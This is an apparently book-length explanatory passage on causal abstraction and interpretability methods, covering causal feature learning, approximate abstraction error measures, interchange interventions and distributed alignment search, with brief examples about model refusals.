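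The proof generalises this reasoning. Two images with different causal effects have equal observed probabilities only if the parameters of the distribution satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Some parameter values don't satisfy it, so the set of values that do has zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the union of their sets also has zero volume.

This lets experimenters run far fewer experiments. They sort the images into observational classes, test one image from each and merge the classes whose images have the same effect. In the example, this takes four experiments, however many images there are. But real data can only estimate the observed probabilities, and a sample of ordinary size can't distinguish an image at 50% from one at 50.1%. The zero-volume result also doesn't imply that exceptions are rare among systems that people have designed or trained, since those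 aren't random draws from the space of distributions.

Knowing the classes of the observed images may also not be enough to predict the effects of new ones. Chalupka and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated images labelled by causal class, then used it to alter images in ways meant to change the behaviour. At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed, because the network had learned a boundary that didn't hold for images outside its training data. They tested the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds, the failure rate was about 6%.

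### Grouping outputs as well, and the El Niño case

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt later extended their method to outputs in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015). They place two outputs in the same class if both are equally likely whatever input the experimenter chooses. They prove that the resulting input and output classes preserve all the information about the input's effects. A finer grouping adds no information, and any other grouping loses information or makes some manipulation ambiguous.

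They tested the method on a simulated population of 100 neurons and 10,000 images. A horizontal bar made some of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fired in a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. Grouping the recordings by appearance would have split each true class in two because of this irrelevant rhythm. The method grouped recordings by which images made them likely, and it recovered the correct classes.

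The simulation also contains an ambiguous manipulation. When an image with a vertical bar is shown, the probability of a pulse is 0 if the image has no horizontal bar and 0.8 if it has one. So "contains a vertical bar" is a valid category for predicting the rhythm but not the pulse.

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) applies the approach to real data, 13,140 pairs of maps showing winds and sea-surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. El Niño is a climate pattern in which part of this region becomes unusually warm, and La Niña is the corresponding cool pattern. The method sorted the maps into four wind states and four temperature states based on how winds and temperatures were related, and two of the temperature states were El Niño and La Niña. Climate scientists usually define El Niño by the average temperature deviation in a rectangular region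 of the Pacific, but the method identified it without using that definition.

This is good evidence that the method can find meaningful categories, but weaker evidence that the categories are causal. The researchers could not control the winds over the Pacific, so they had only observational data and could not run the experiments the theorem requires. According to Beckers and colleagues, the model assumes that winds affect temperatures and ignores feedback from temperatures to winds. It also requires a wind state to have a well-defined effect regardless of how the individual winds produce that state. They note that the resulting description only approximates the actual outcomes.

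Exact categories may be rare. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that a system's classes may be barely coarser than its individual inputs and outputs. They also find that almost no system allows a still coarser pair of variables, such as "horizontal bar" and "pulse", that omits some of the causal information but keeps every manipulation unambiguous. When such a pair exists, they take it as a strong sign that the system contains independent mechanisms. An exactly uniform category in a trained network would likewise be surprising and would need an explanation.

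### Conditional irrelevance

In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, the philosopher James Woodward states a similar requirement without using partitions. He argues that a few high-level variables can replace the many low-level ones that affect an outcome when the low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant. Detail is conditionally irrelevant if, once interventions have fixed the high-level variables, further interventions on it that leave those variables unchanged do not change the outcome.

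In the cholesterol variant, the split between HDL and LDL is conditionally irrelevant to heart disease given total cholesterol, but in the main example it is relevant. In the refusal example, the fictional framing still matters to the model when we know that a request is in the dangerous category, so the category fails, as total cholesterol does in the main example.

The requirement is stronger than the idea that different low-level states can realise the same high-level state. A medium total has two realisations in both versions of the cholesterol example, but they have the same effect only in the variant. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) argues that conditional irrelevance is central to understanding how far a high-level explanation can stand on its own.

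The most serious objection to using conditional irrelevance as a criterion of valid levels is that it is too easy to satisfy. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, makes a related objection to proportionality, the idea that an explanation should cite a cause at the level of detail that matters to the effect. She argues that we cannot use proportionality, taken literally, to choose between levels. She also argues that if we strengthen it by requiring the cited causes to cover all the possibilities, it favours explanations so high-level that they are nearly vacuous.

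Both problems also arise with prompts. If we put every prompt in its own category, no further detail about the prompt could make a difference, so conditional irrelevance would hold trivially. For a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, it would also hold with just two categories, the prompts the model refuses and the prompts it answers. But the resulting law, that the model refuses the prompts it refuses, is true of every such model and predicts nothing.

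In practice, conditional irrelevance is best treated as necessary for an exact law but not sufficient for a useful one.

A useful law also needs a category that someone can recognise without first running the model, such as "requests for instructions to make a nerve agent". Such a law can turn out to be false, so it is informative when it passes a test.

The requirement can also hold in part. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for cases where knowing the high-level facts makes only some of the low-level detail irrelevant. For example, whether a model refuses a dangerous request might depend on whether the request is framed as fiction but not on its language. A law could then ignore the language but would have to mention the framing.

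### Whether ordinary prompt categories are uniform

People usually define prompt categories by topic or purpose, but a network may not treat all the prompts in such a category alike. For example, GPT-3 had trouble with slightly altered false-belief stories, even though they belonged to the same category as the originals.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a similar warning about experiments on a model's internal state. In their main example, changing some activations makes a model refuse. This result supports a claim about the prompts and conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the same change would work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also cite research in which disabling part of a network suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the finding did not hold reliably when the inputs changed. These cases are evidence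 against assuming that a category is uniform, but they don't measure how much rewording alone changes a refusal rate.

A researcher can measure that fairly simply by writing 50 versions of one request, sampling 100 replies to each and comparing the refusal rates. If every version had a 79.5% chance of refusal, sampling noise alone would give the 50 rates a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If half the versions had a 99% chance and half a 60% chance, the standard deviation would be about 20 points, a difference the researcher would easily notice.

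A narrow spread would be weaker evidence, because it would cover only the kinds of wording the researcher thought to try. Suppose the model always answers 2% of the possible wordings and refuses the rest. A random sample of 50 wordings would miss all the exceptions 36% of the time, but a user who kept trying new wordings would eventually find one.

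## Approximate abstraction: measuring the disagreement

A description is not an exact abstraction if it fails even one comparison. In the three-neuron vote with weights 2, 1 and 1, the rule "at least two on" gives the wrong output for one of the eight neuron states, (1, 0, 0). The opposite rule, "at most one on", gives the wrong output for the other seven. Neither rule is exact, but the first is clearly better, and we need a number to measure the difference.

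Beckers and colleagues define several measures of this disagreement. They argue that high-level models in science are usually only approximate abstractions. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but useful for predicting and controlling them.

### The worst-case error

We first choose a metric, which is a measure of distance between high-level states. For the vote, we can add the difference between the counts to the difference between the outputs, so the states (C = 1, Y = 1) and (C = 1, Y = 0) are a distance of 1 apart. For each context and allowed intervention, we then measure the distance between the results of the two routes that the agreement equation compares. The abstraction error is

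d(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U of [max over u and i of the distance between τ(M_L(u, i)) and M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))].

The maximum is over all contexts u and allowed interventions i, and the minimum is over surjective context maps. M_H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of M_L if this error is at most α. If α is 0, the definition reduces to that of an exact τ-abstraction. The definition assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values.

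The worst-case error of the vote is 1, because the two outputs differ by 1 when we set the neurons to (1, 0, 0), whichever context map we use. The opposite rule also has a worst-case error of 1. The worst case is the right measure for someone who needs a guarantee about every allowed case, including those an adversary would pick. It is a poor way to compare two imperfect descriptions, because it doesn't measure how often each one fails.

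The error also depends on the metric. If we count a wrong output ten times as heavily, the vote's error becomes 10. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of metric to the researcher, because one researcher may care about a variable that another ignores.

Choosing the context map that minimizes the disagreement can hide an error in the high-level model. Suppose a network copies a single binary input to its output, and a high-level model outputs the opposite value. If the input appears only in the context, a context map that swaps 0 and 1 makes the two models agree perfectly, although anyone who used the high-level model in the ordinary way would always get the wrong answer. The vote avoids this problem because its neurons copy the inputs and the count is part of the high-level state. For a behavioural law, we should fix the input categories in advance instead of choosing them to minimize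 the disagreement.

An older way to compare causal models uses only their graphs, which show which variables directly affect which others. The structural Hamming distance counts the arrows on which two graphs differ. It is 0 between the vote with equal weights and the vote with weights 2, 1 and 1, because every neuron affects the output in both. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs of variables for which intervening on one has different effects on the other in the two models. With all inputs equally likely, it is 3 for the two votes, one for each pair of a neuron and the output. Beckers and colleagues point out that this measure ignores the size of the differences and covers only interventions on single variables. It also requires both models to have the same variables, so it can't compare a network with a summary of it.

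### Expected error and threshold error

If we know how likely each context is, we can average over contexts instead of taking the worst one. The expected error is the average distance under the worst allowed intervention. The context map must also turn the low-level distribution over contexts into the high-level one.

Suppose all eight inputs to the vote are equally likely and we allow only the empty intervention. The expected error is then 1/8 for "at least two on" and 7/8 for the opposite rule. If we also allow interventions on the neurons, the expected error for "at least two on" rises to 1, because setting the neurons to (1, 0, 0) produces a disagreement in every context and the definition still uses the worst intervention.

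We can also average over interventions, so that no single one determines the whole result. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) does this with a probability distribution over low-level interventions. If we give equal weight to the eight ways of setting all three neurons, the vote's error is again 1/8. If we give equal weight to all 27 interventions that have a high-level image, the error falls to 1/24, because only nine of the 216 comparisons fail. Many of the added interventions set the output directly, so the rule cannot produce an error there. A researcher can therefore lower the average error by adding easy tests.

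An average can also hide the size of individual errors. A model that is always wrong by 0.1 degrees has the same expected error, 0.1 degrees, as one that is exactly right 99% of the time and wrong by 10 degrees otherwise. The threshold error distinguishes them by measuring the probability, under the worst allowed intervention, that the distance is at least some chosen value β. With β set at 5 degrees, the threshold error is 0 for the first model and 1% for the second.

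This measure is useful when only large errors are harmful. If a model's expected error is e, its threshold error is at most e/β, which in the example is 0.1/5, or 2%. In the vote, every distance is either 0 or 1, so the threshold error equals the expected error for any β above 0 and up to 1.

### How interventions are carried out

We can carry out "set the count to 1" by turning on any one of the three neurons, and the high-level rule is wrong only for the heavy neuron, n₁. Beckers and colleagues describe such cases with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each low-level implementation of a high-level intervention. They average the distance over contexts and implementations for each high-level intervention, then take the largest average.

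The error for "set the count to 1" equals p, the probability that the experimenter uses the heavy neuron. It is 1/3 if each neuron is equally likely, 1 if the experimenter always uses the heavy neuron, and 0 if the experimenter never uses it. The network and the description are the same in all these cases, so the difference in error comes from how the experimenter carries out the intervention. The best rule can also change, because when p is above 1/2, "at least one on" predicts the effect of setting the count to 1 better than "at least two on" does.

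(The formal definition gives every allowed implementation a positive probability. "Always" and "never" therefore require us to remove the other implementations from the allowed set, or to treat these cases as limits.)

If the inputs are equally likely, the error for the whole model is the larger of p and 1/8. The 1/8 is the error under the empty intervention, and no choice of implementation can reduce it. So an experimenter who avoids the heavy neuron still can't bring the overall error to 0 as long as the network's own inputs sometimes turn on that neuron alone.

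In physical systems, we often know something about the implementation. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average, but a heater with a fan is much more likely to spread the heat evenly. A model of the room can reasonably give the uneven distribution very little weight.

Without such knowledge, treating all implementations as equally likely may be physically meaningless, as Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) warn in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*. In a neural network, it would give weight to many combinations of activations that no input produces. An interchange test instead takes its implementations from the network's runs on other inputs, so its score is an average that depends on which inputs the researcher samples. A low average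 error also offers little protection against someone who can choose the implementation, such as the user in the earlier example who makes only fictional requests.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, note that most definitions of abstraction are not well defined when low-level interventions with different effects correspond to the same high-level intervention. They introduce projected abstractions, which extend the definition to these cases, and show how to construct one from the low-level model.

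### Combining an approximation with an exact abstraction

Ideally, we could build every approximate abstraction in two steps, one that simplifies without error and one that introduces a known error. Beckers and colleagues prove a result for each order of the steps, using worst-case distances.

Suppose first that M_H is an exact abstraction of the network, and that we replace it with another high-level model that has the same variables but slightly different rules. If the two high-level models always give states within α of each other, the new one is a τ-α approximate abstraction of the network, because the exact abstraction adds no error. For example, if a simpler model's temperature prediction is always within half a degree of an exact model's, it is also within half a degree of the underlying system's temperature.

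The reverse order is less safe. Suppose we idealise the network first, perhaps by ignoring small weights, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction of the idealised network. If the real and idealised networks always stay within α of each other, the high-level model is a τ-kα approximate abstraction of the real network, where

k = the maximum of [high-level distance after applying τ] / [low-level distance before applying τ].

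The maximum covers all contexts and allowed interventions for which the two networks differ. The factor k is needed because α is a distance between low-level states, and the abstraction map can turn a small low-level distance into a large high-level one.

When τ uses a threshold, k can be large. Suppose τ calls a feature "on" when an activation is at least 0.5, and in some context the activation is 0.495 in the idealised network and 0.505 in the real one. This low-level error of 0.01 changes the high-level value from 0 to 1, so k is 1/0.01 = 100, and the bound kα is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the difference across the threshold were 0.001, k would be 1,000.

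If the largest low-level error is 0.01 but a difference of only 0.001 crosses the threshold somewhere else, the bound becomes 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This bound is useless, because a binary variable can never be wrong by more than 1. Checking how close the activations get to the threshold gives a better guarantee. If every activation in the idealised network is more than 0.01 from the threshold, and the real network's activations never differ from these by more than 0.01, the feature always has the same value in both networks.

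Averages are much less sensitive to small errors. If τ averages 100 activations and each is wrong by at most 0.01, the average is also wrong by at most 0.01. If τ adds them up instead, the error can reach 1. So even if an idealised network is "close" to the real one, we can't conclude much about a high-level description until we know how the abstraction map affects small differences.

### Approximate abstractions that do not split

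Some approximate abstractions can be built in only one of these orders. The vote with weights 2, 1 and 1 is a simple example. We can first replace the network with the equal-weights network, whose output differs by 1 when only the heavy neuron is on, and then summarise that network exactly by the count. But we can't start with an exact count model of the original network and then adjust its rules, because no such model exists.

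Beckers and colleagues give an example in which a causal loop prevents exact abstraction. In their low-level model, X₁ copies an input, X₂ copies X₁, and X₃ copies X₂. The high-level model combines X₁ and X₃ into one variable, Y₁, and represents X₂ as another, Y₂. Changing X₁ changes X₂, so Y₂ must depend on Y₁. But changing X₂ changes X₃, so Y₁ must also depend on Y₂. An acyclic high-level model with these variables therefore can't be exact. The same problem could arise if a researcher grouped an early layer of a network with a late one and treated the layer between them as a separate step.

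In another example, the other order is impossible. The low-level variables A, B and C are binary, and the only high-level variables are whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C. The high-level model always predicts that neither pair differs. The allowed low-level interventions set A or B to 0 or 1, or change nothing, and all of these count as the empty intervention at the high level. For the prediction to be exact, B would have to equal A whenever we set A, and A would have to equal B whenever we set B, which is impossible in an acyclic low-level model. The high-level model is still an approximate abstraction, with an error of √2 under Euclidean distance.

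For a constructive map, where each high-level variable summarises its own separate group of low-level variables, an intermediate low-level model always exists. Beckers and colleagues prove that we can find it in time polynomial in the number of interventions times the number of contexts. But the intermediate model may be far from the original network. Any two finite models with compatible variables and interventions have some finite error, so the theorem applies to bad descriptions as well as good ones, and is not evidence that the network is close to an ideal implementation of the algorithm.

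### The Jensen-Shannon alternative

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, raise two objections to choosing a metric on high-level outcomes. First, we can't choose the metric until we have chosen the high-level variables, so a researcher comparing candidate descriptions has to decide how much each new variable matters before finding out whether it is any good. Second, choosing a metric well requires detailed knowledge of how people will use the model. If we have that knowledge, we can judge the model directly by the actions it recommends, but otherwise we need a measure of general resemblance that will serve many uses.

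They propose comparing probability distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose one of two distributions and then draw an outcome from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average number of bits of information that the outcome gives about the coin toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence.

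To apply this to an abstraction, the researcher specifies how to carry out each high-level intervention, as with an intervention distribution. Each intervention then gives two distributions, one from running the high-level model and one from intervening on the low-level model and summarising the result. The abstraction error is the largest distance between the two over all high-level interventions. The table compares the two approaches for the vote when we set the count to 1.

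| How often the heavy neuron is used | Expected error | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| One third of the time | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Always | 1 | 1 |

The two scales agree at the ends but not in between, so we can't compare an error of 0.07 on one with an error of 0.07 on the other.

Rischel and Weichwald also describe a game that measures the error by experiment. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin to decide whether to perform it on the real system or simulate it with the model. The other player sees the intervention and the outcome, and states a probability p that the outcome is real. This second player scores 1 + log₂ p if it is real and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it is simulated. The best possible average score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence for that intervention. A weak player scores lower, so a low score is good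 evidence of a small error only if the player is good at spotting differences.

The objections to metrics are reasonable when the purpose of a description is unknown, but less convincing when we know part of that purpose. Someone who evaluates refusals may know that answering a dangerous request is much worse than refusing a harmless one, without knowing every decision that will depend on the evaluation. A metric can include that knowledge, an advantage that Rischel and Weichwald themselves acknowledge.

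The Jensen-Shannon distance treats any two distinct outcomes as equally different. If a network that adds digits outputs 9.01 where the high-level model predicts 9, the distance between these two deterministic outputs is 1, the same as if the network had output 500. The measure is therefore poor for deterministic numerical outputs, but more natural for a language model's next-token probabilities, which form a distribution over separate options. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses a pointwise measure such as squared error for deterministic models and a divergence between distributions for stochastic ones. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) allows any distance or divergence and takes its maximum over sets of high-level variables.

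### Errors along a chain of abstractions

The main argument for the Jensen-Shannon distance is that it lets researchers bound the total error when they simplify a network in stages. Rischel and Weichwald prove that if one model summarises a network with error e₁, and a second summarises the first with error e₂, then the second summarises the network with an error of at most e₁ + e₂. Their theorem covers acyclic models with finitely many variables and values. A researcher who simplifies a network in five steps, each with an error of at most 0.05, can therefore conclude, without comparing the last model with the network, that the total error is at most 0.25.

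With some common measures, the overall error can exceed the sum of the errors from each step. Rischel and Weichwald describe a model of two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. They simplify it in two steps, removing the influence of one air conditioner and then the other. They measure the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. When both air conditioners are set to 100, the two steps have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the overall divergence is 1.52, more than twice their sum. They also prove that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is arbitrarily small. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

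The proof depends on two properties of the distance. First, it obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Second, processing two distributions in the same way never increases the distance between them, so an abstraction map can't amplify an error as it can when k is large.

But this second property helps less than it seems to in the threshold example. The activations 0.495 and 0.505 are different outcomes, each with probability 1, so their Jensen-Shannon distance is already 1 before we apply the threshold. The threshold can't amplify the error because this tiny low-level difference already counts as the largest possible error.

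Errors based on a metric can also be added along a chain to bound the total error, if no map in the chain increases distances. Rischel and Weichwald call such maps short; in Beckers and colleagues' terms, k is at most 1. A researcher who uses averages can therefore have both a meaningful metric and this bound, which is usually impossible with thresholds.

Neither approach lets us work out the error of a whole model from the errors of its parts. Zennaro and colleagues show that Jensen-Shannon errors add along a chain of abstractions but not across the mechanisms inside a model. Even if we know the errors for two separate interventions, we still have to test the two together. The number of combinations of intervened and measured variables can grow roughly as 4ⁿ for n high-level variables, so ten variables could require about a million checks.

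### When the lowest error picks the wrong model

A high-level model with only one possible state is uninformative, yet its error is 0. It always predicts that state, and τ maps every low-level state to it, so the two routes always agree. Zennaro and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, information loss, which compares the network's detailed results with an attempt to reconstruct them from the high-level model's output.

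They tested both measures on a simulated model of smoking and lung cancer. They chose one abstraction for the lowest consistency error (the disagreement between the two routes) and another for the lowest information loss. When they set smoking to 1, the abstraction chosen for consistency predicted a positive health index with probability 0.797, the same as the detailed model. The one chosen for information loss predicted 0.799, where the detailed model gave 0.681. But when they fed the results back into the detailed model to predict car accidents, the abstraction chosen for information loss was closer to the correct probability of 0.766. It gave 0.680, while the one chosen for consistency gave 0.341.

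In a second simulation, guarding against many interventions made the abstraction less accurate for the one the researchers cared about. They selected abstractions by their worst error over different sets of interventions, then used them to predict the effect of the environment on lung cancer. The abstraction selected over a broad set was wrong by 22 to 28 percentage points, while one selected over a narrower, more relevant set was wrong by 12 to 18.

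Fixing the high-level model in advance rules out the one-state solution. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) take both models and the matching of their variables as given, and learn only how the values correspond. They look for the correspondence with the smallest worst-case Jensen-Shannon error. They used the method to combine small datasets from laboratories in France and the UK on coatings for electric-vehicle batteries.

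## Interchange interventions: running the test on a network

To calculate an abstraction error for a network, we need an abstraction map τ from activations to high-level values, but nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations in a trained network means "the sum is 9". Interchange interventions let us run the test without writing τ down. An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's internal state on one input, the base, with the state of the same part on another input, the source, as in the earlier swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5). Many researchers call this activation patching.

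### The procedure

1. State the algorithm as a high-level model. For the adder, this could be S = x₁ + x₂, then y = S + x₃.
2. Propose where each intermediate variable sits in the network, for example that neuron h₁ holds S. We already know which activations are the inputs and outputs.
3. Run the network on a source input and record the activations at the proposed place.
4. Run the network on a base input, but put the recorded activations in that place and let the later layers compute as usual.
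5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, by giving S its value from the source and taking everything else from the base.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In approximate abstraction terms, 1 − IIA is the average error when the distance between two outputs is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the source and the base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network and the high-level model agree on ordinary inputs. If the high-level model has several intermediate variables, each can take its value from a different source, with all the swaps happening at once.

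### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the high-level model has one intermediate variable V, which we align with a group of activations Z. Geiger and colleagues (2021) argue that the model is a constructive abstraction of the network if their outputs match for every pair of base and source inputs.

We can build the missing map, τ, from the network's own runs. If an input produces the pattern z in Z, τ maps z to V's value on that input. The agreement equation then holds for V by definition, and it holds for the output because every swap succeeded.

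This works only if no pattern z arises from two inputs with different values of V. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that if one did, the abstraction would not hold for that alignment. For the adder, a perfect score already rules this out, because two sources with the same z must give the same output after a swap, while two different values of S always give different values of S + x₃. But if a variable's value in the algorithm sometimes makes no difference to any output, we have to check the condition separately.

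The result also requires testing every pair rather than a sample, and it covers only input-restricted interventions, which set Z to a pattern that some input produces. Geiger and colleagues can still call the relation constructive because their version of τ does not have to assign a high-level value to any other pattern.

With several intermediate variables, swapping one at a time can miss a false description. For example, a network might compute the same yes-or-no answer five times and output the majority. A false description might treat only the first four variables as copies of the answer and the fifth as recording whether the prompt starts with a vowel. Swapping any one variable leaves the majority unchanged in both the network and the description, so the description passes every such test. If we instead swap two of the first four from a source with the opposite answer, those four are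 tied. The fifth variable then decides the description's output, which can differ from the network's.

Even joint swaps are an incomplete test if we compare only final outputs. If one intermediate variable affects another in the algorithm, swapping the first should also change the second in the way the algorithm specifies. A correct final output doesn't establish that this change happened inside the network.

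### Two neurons that mix the sum with the third digit

So far we have assumed that S has its own neurons. A different network for the same task could have hidden neurons p = S + x₃ and q = S − x₃ and output y = p.

| Input | S | x₃ | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 15 |

If we take S from the source and x₃ from the base, the algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping p gives 15, because p also contains the source's third digit. Swapping q gives 6, because the output doesn't depend on q. Over all one million pairs, swapping p has an IIA of 10%, since it succeeds only when the two inputs have the same third digit. Swapping q has an IIA of 6.7%, since it succeeds only when the two inputs have the same S. Swapping both neurons copies the whole hidden layer and does no better than swapping p.

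Yet the hidden layer does contain S, along a direction that belongs to neither neuron. We can describe the same pair of numbers by two other coordinates,

a = (p + q)/√2 = √2·S and b = (p − q)/√2 = √2·x₃,

which amounts to turning the axes by 45°. On the base, a and b are both 3√2, and on the source a is 9√2. We replace a, keep b, and turn the axes back. This gives p = (9√2 + 3√2)/√2 = 12 and q = (9√2 − 3√2)/√2 = 6, so the network outputs 12. The same swap succeeds for all million pairs.

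No change of coordinates could isolate the rival sum T = x₂ + x₃ in this layer, because the inputs (4, 5, 6) and (5, 4, 6) produce the same p and q but have different values of T, 11 and 10.

The perfect score for S still deserves some suspicion. The network doesn't use q to compute its output, so it never separates S from x₃. The experimenter separates them by using q to work out how much of p is due to S. The test shows that changing a controls the output just as changing S would, but it doesn't show that any later part of the network uses S as a separate quantity.

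### Distributed alignment search

We could find the right coordinates in the p and q network by algebra, but in a trained network we have to search for them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the coordinates by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks.

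DAS starts with a matrix R that rotates the activations h of some layer. It assigns the first k rotated coordinates to a high-level variable and performs the swap there:

h_new = R⁻¹(the first k coordinates of R·h_source, together with the remaining coordinates of R·h_base).

The network then computes its output from h_new. A loss function measures how far this output is from the one the algorithm gives after the same swap, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the total loss over many pairs. The 2023 experiments used cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low probability to the algorithm's output. Training changes only R, not the network's weights or the algorithm. The researcher must also choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, usually by trying several options. R could be any invertible, differentiable map, but a rotation is easier to train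 and restricts the search much more.

For the p and q network, R has a single parameter, the angle θ. Swapping the coordinate p·cos θ + q·sin θ gives these outputs:

| Angle θ | Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (swap p) | 15 | 15 |
| 90° (swap q) | 6 | 9 |
| −26.6° | 12 | 12.2 |
| 45° | 12 | 14 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 12 | 14 |

With only the first pair, training could arrive at −26.6°, which gives zero loss but picks out the wrong coordinate. The second pair rules that out. A rotation of a real layer has thousands or millions of parameters, so training it requires many varied pairs. The fair test of a learned rotation is its IIA on pairs not used in training.

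In the DAS paper's small example, the output depends on both neurons, so it doesn't raise the same suspicion. The network computes the logical "and" of two inputs, coded as 0 and 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true). Replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the output to "true". Swapping in the source's value for the first neuron gives a total of about 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, and then restore the rotation, the total is about 1.88 and the network outputs "true".

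### Early results on trained networks

Before DAS, researchers tested possible locations one by one. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2021 with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". A classifier built on BERT, an early language model, labelled 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

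The algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences, works out the logical relation between each pair, and combines these relations step by step. For each of 13 phrase relations, the researchers tried dozens of places in BERT where the network might store it. They sampled 1,000 examples and ran the swap for all one million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between any two members succeeded in both directions and at least one swap was supposed to change the answer.

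In BERT, this set contained 383 of the 1,000 examples for the relation between the two object noun phrases, and 55 to 214 for each of the other 12 relations. In the LSTM, no set contained more than 25 examples. So BERT had at least some of the algorithm's structure, while the LSTM had almost none.

The agreement is exact within each set, which an overall success rate could not have shown. But the researchers found the sets by looking at the results, so we can't tell in advance whether a new sentence pair belongs to one. The evidence for this variable over similar ones is also weak in places. When the researchers changed the hypothesis so that the variable also depended on the premise's subject noun, the largest set still had 372 examples.

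The 2023 DAS paper used a simpler task, called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then tested three algorithms that also solve it perfectly.

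| Intermediate variables | Best IIA with DAS, layer 1 | Best IIA with DAS, layer 2 | Best IIA with DAS, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 55% | 52% |

Chance is about 50%, so the network's first layer behaves as if it stores the two equality relations, and no layer shows signs of storing the first object's identity for later use. The relations become hard to swap in the later layers, probably because the network has already begun to combine them. For the algorithm with both relations, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, and the grouping of single neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. The same algorithm passes perfectly in rotated coordinates, but a researcher without DAS would have rejected it.

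These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three training runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotations. As a check, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks that did no better than chance at the task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take these results as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour out of random structure, although the rise in very wide networks suggests that a large enough search space can account for part of a high score.

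The same paper also gives a case where a perfect score was misleading about what the network stored. A version of BERT judged sentence pairs that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesised variable was whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found coordinates in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation, trained inside those coordinates, isolated the identity of the first word with an IIA of up to 98%. The coordinates held the two words, not the relation between them. Copying both words also copies their relation, so the swap succeeds whether the coordinates store the relation or only the words. In the equality network, the same check gave an IIA of only about 50%, which supports the claim that this network stores the relation itself.

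### Current practice

By 2025, there were enough methods for finding variables that researchers needed a common way to compare them. Mueller and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has one track for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task and another for finding causal variables. Each task in the causal-variable track comes with an algorithm that contains variables, such as the carried one in two-digit addition. A method must re-describe a layer's activations as a set of features and choose the features that correspond to a given variable. The benchmark then scores the method using interchange interventions.

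DAS did best on this track. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a large set of mostly inactive features, did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison slightly favors DAS because it trains on swaps like those used for scoring, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without using information about the task.

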